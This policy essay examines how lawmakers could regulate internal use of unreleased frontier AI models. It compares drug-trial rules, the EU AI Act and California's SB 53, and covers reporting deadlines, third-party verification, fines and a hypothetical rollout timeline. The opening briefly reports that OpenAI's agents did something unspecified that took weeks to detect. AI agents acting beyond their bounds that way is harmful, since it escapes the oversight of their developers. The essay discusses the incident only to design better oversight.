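The drug rules also show how a company could avoid or delay a report. A reaction is "unexpected" only if the company's own documents do not already list it, so under a similar rule an AI developer could avoid reports by listing every conceivable failure in advance. The 15-day limit starts when the company decides that an event qualifies, so a slow internal inquiry postpones the deadline. The seven-day limit starts when the company first receives the information. That starting point is the better model for AI, since OpenAI took about eight weeks from the first warning signs to recognise what its agents had done.

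### Checking what companies say

ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from an American advocacy group, points out that SB 53 has no systematic way to verify compliance. Enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Kwon and Casper describe one possible remedy, which is to make companies submit test data and methods along with their summaries. Lawmakers could also set standards for an adequate risk assessment and decide in advance what officials do when a company reports a high risk.

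*Trust but Verify* takes a similar approach. Companies hold much of the expertise, so they design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, and government bodies check the claims. The report advises California to strengthen its system of outside evaluation and make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed laws that create a framework for independent verification organisations and a state registry of AI auditors, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). The state is due to certify verifiers by 2028.

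Independent checking is expensive. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in used $400,000 worth of tokens, the units of text AI companies charge for. The inquiry ran on credits that OpenAI paid for. A verifier that depends on the company it is checking may find it hard to press for more, though OpenAI's funding does not show that METR was biased. The company can also choose a lenient verifier or ask it a narrow question. A regulator could reduce both problems by charging all large developers a fee, then hiring the verifier and setting the questions itself.

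Even an independent verifier may not be able to measure the danger. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says that outside assessment can reduce conflicts of interest, but that it is notoriously hard to build tests that reliably measure what assessors want to measure. Its companion piece, *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people. For instance, a company that passed an easy test could cite the result in its defense after an accident.

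None of this works without penalties large enough to matter to a large company. Before passing SB 53, legislators cut its maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. Kwon and Casper list stronger options, including fines scaled to revenue, personal liability for executives who knowingly misrepresent an internal model, and a ban on releasing models until the company complies internally. A release ban would matter most to a company with a valuable product ready to release, but it would do nothing about a model the company never planned to sell. For those models, whistleblowers may be the only reliable source of information about a breach.

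### Publicity and expiry

An exemption needs a rule on publicity, as Payactiv's "CFPB-approved" slogan shows. A drug company may publish scientific findings about an experimental drug but may not promote it as safe or effective. *California SB 53* (AGORA, 2025) bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. It would probably still allow a developer to say truthfully that officials had reviewed its model, even if that left a flattering impression.

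The law could prescribe how a company describes a review, so that it says which version officials examined, when, and for which dangers. Forbidding companies to mention reviews would keep these useful facts from customers. Even with prescribed wording, a company might rely on its investors or partners to boast about the review, so the regulator should publish the same facts.

An exemption should also lapse unless the regulator gives written reasons for extending it, because the Canadian crypto waivers show how easily temporary relief can continue. CIPL's *Learning from Practice* (2025), a think tank's guide to sandbox design, recommends clear exit criteria and published exit reports. The drug rules set no fixed end date, but a company must not unduly prolong a trial once it appears to have enough data to apply for approval.

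A hard deadline on the exemption could push a developer to release a model early so that it can keep using the model. When the exemption expires, the model should therefore come under the full duties for internal use, so that the developer can keep using it without releasing it. A developer might try to get a new exemption period by retraining a model slightly and renaming it. Versions built from the same model could share an end date, but this rule becomes hard to apply when each generation is built from the last.

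### An invented example

In a hypothetical timeline, a large American developer finishes training a frontier model on day 0. On day 10, 20 researchers get access, some of them in an EU office. On day 60, 3,000 staff start using the model for everyday work. Outside partners, including European companies, receive it on day 120, and the developer releases it worldwide on day 180.

Under the redesigned exemption, the developer must give notice when training ends. It can then test the model with up to 50 users, within a computing cap and without access to the company's live code. It must give 30 days' notice, including its test data, before exceeding any of these limits. The regulator can object then or later. The figures are illustrative.

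| Event | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | Redesigned exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0: training ends | Notice may already be due (uncertain) | No notice about this model | Notice due |
| Day 10: 20 researchers | Notice due within two weeks if internal use counts (uncertain) | Any assessment of internal risks goes into the next periodic summary | Testing within limits |
| Day 60: 3,000 staff | As on day 10 (uncertain) | Internal review if the use is "extensive" (uncertain) | Second notice due by day 30 |
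| Day 120: partners | Duties begin if this is placing on the market (uncertain) | Public report, unless partners mainly develop or evaluate the model (uncertain) | Further notice due by day 90 |
| Day 180: release | Model duties apply | Public report due, if not already published | Exemption ends and release duties apply |
| Days without outside notice | 0 to 180 | 10 to 180 | 0 |

The EU figure depends on which reading of the Act is correct. If the duty to notify the Commission can arise during training, officials know about the model by day 0. If the duty starts when staff in the EU first use the model, notice is due by day 24. If it starts only when the model is placed on the market, notice is due by day 134, provided that supplying the partners counts as placement. If supplying them doesn't count, outsiders may first hear of the model when the company releases it on day 180.

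In California, the date of notice depends on the company's own timetable. If the company assesses the risks of internal use on day 10, its next three-monthly summary could be due at any time from that day to about day 100. If it makes the assessment only on day 60, the summary could arrive as late as about day 150. In that case, a public report would come first, on day 120, if the partners were using the model for their own work. A company with a longer reporting schedule, and partners who only evaluated the model, might not give notice until day 180. The company must already have a public safety framework on day 0, but the framework describes its procedures and need not mention the new model.

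The redesigned exemption scores zero because it requires notice on day 0, but that score holds only if the company complies. More usefully, the exemption gives the regulator 30 days to review the evidence before 3,000 people start to depend on the model. However, if the company had decided on the wider rollout only on day 50, its staff would have had to wait until day 80 for the model.

### Universities and small developers

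These conditions would be unnecessary for most AI research, and a threshold on computing power frees nearly all universities and small firms from them. When California's Department of Technology reviews the thresholds in SB 53, it must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify it. Outsiders would have difficulty verifying a private company's revenue, and a revenue threshold misses a well-funded laboratory with few sales. A threshold on computing spending would cover such a laboratory, though officials would need access to its accounts.

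New York explicitly exempts universities' academic research, which is simple but might encourage a company to move sensitive work into a university partnership. An exemption could instead depend on risk, as it does in the drug rules. A study of a drug already on sale usually needs no filing if it does not significantly increase the risks, is not meant to support new claims for the product, and has ethical review and patients' consent. Similarly, academics could study released models without giving notice unless they planned to add a dangerous capability to a frontier model.

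A small research group may not know whether its experiment crosses that line, so it would need quick advice. Britain's data protection regulator answers novel questions from innovators within 15 working days, according to CIPL, and an AI regulator could offer a similar service.

### Secrets, expertise and relocation

Developers have reason to worry about leaks, even though SB 53 already keeps internal-use reports confidential and lets only officials with a specific need see them. Kwon and Casper note that banking, nuclear and drug regulators already handle commercial secrets. But a government archive describing every unreleased frontier model would attract spies as well as competitors. The regulator could keep only the short notices and read the detailed test data on the company's premises. This would be slower but would leave fewer copies to steal.

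A shortage of qualified staff is harder to solve. *New Drug Antibiotic and Biologic Drug Product Regulations* describes a process that gives reviewers little time to decide, even at the FDA, which has decades of experience. The number of filings would be manageable. If ten developers each gave notice of ten models a year, the regulator would receive 100 notices, about as many as the applications to the FCA's sandbox in 2025. But reviewing them would take rarer skills than reviewing sandbox applications, and the developers want to hire the same people. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, one writer has joined California's emergency office, another has joined Anthropic and an adviser has joined OpenAI. A regulator with few experts should check the first notice only briefly and concentrate its experts on the second, when a model is about to gain users and permissions.

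Research might also move to places with looser rules. In GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, Lidiard, Vereschak and colleagues (2026) report that frontier companies have sometimes released models late in the EU and UK, or not at all. Their report covers products, and a company can move an internal model more easily because no customers lose access. Within the EU, Ahern warns that firms may look for the most favorable national sandbox if countries interpret the AI Act differently.

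A law can reduce developers' incentive to move abroad by covering every developer that sells frontier models in its territory, wherever the developer trains and tests them. A company could then escape the law only by stopping sales there. Few would do that to avoid filing a short notice, though more might if each experiment needed approval. The law would still not cover a developer that sells nothing in the territory, and officials would have trouble inspecting a laboratory abroad without help from that country's government.
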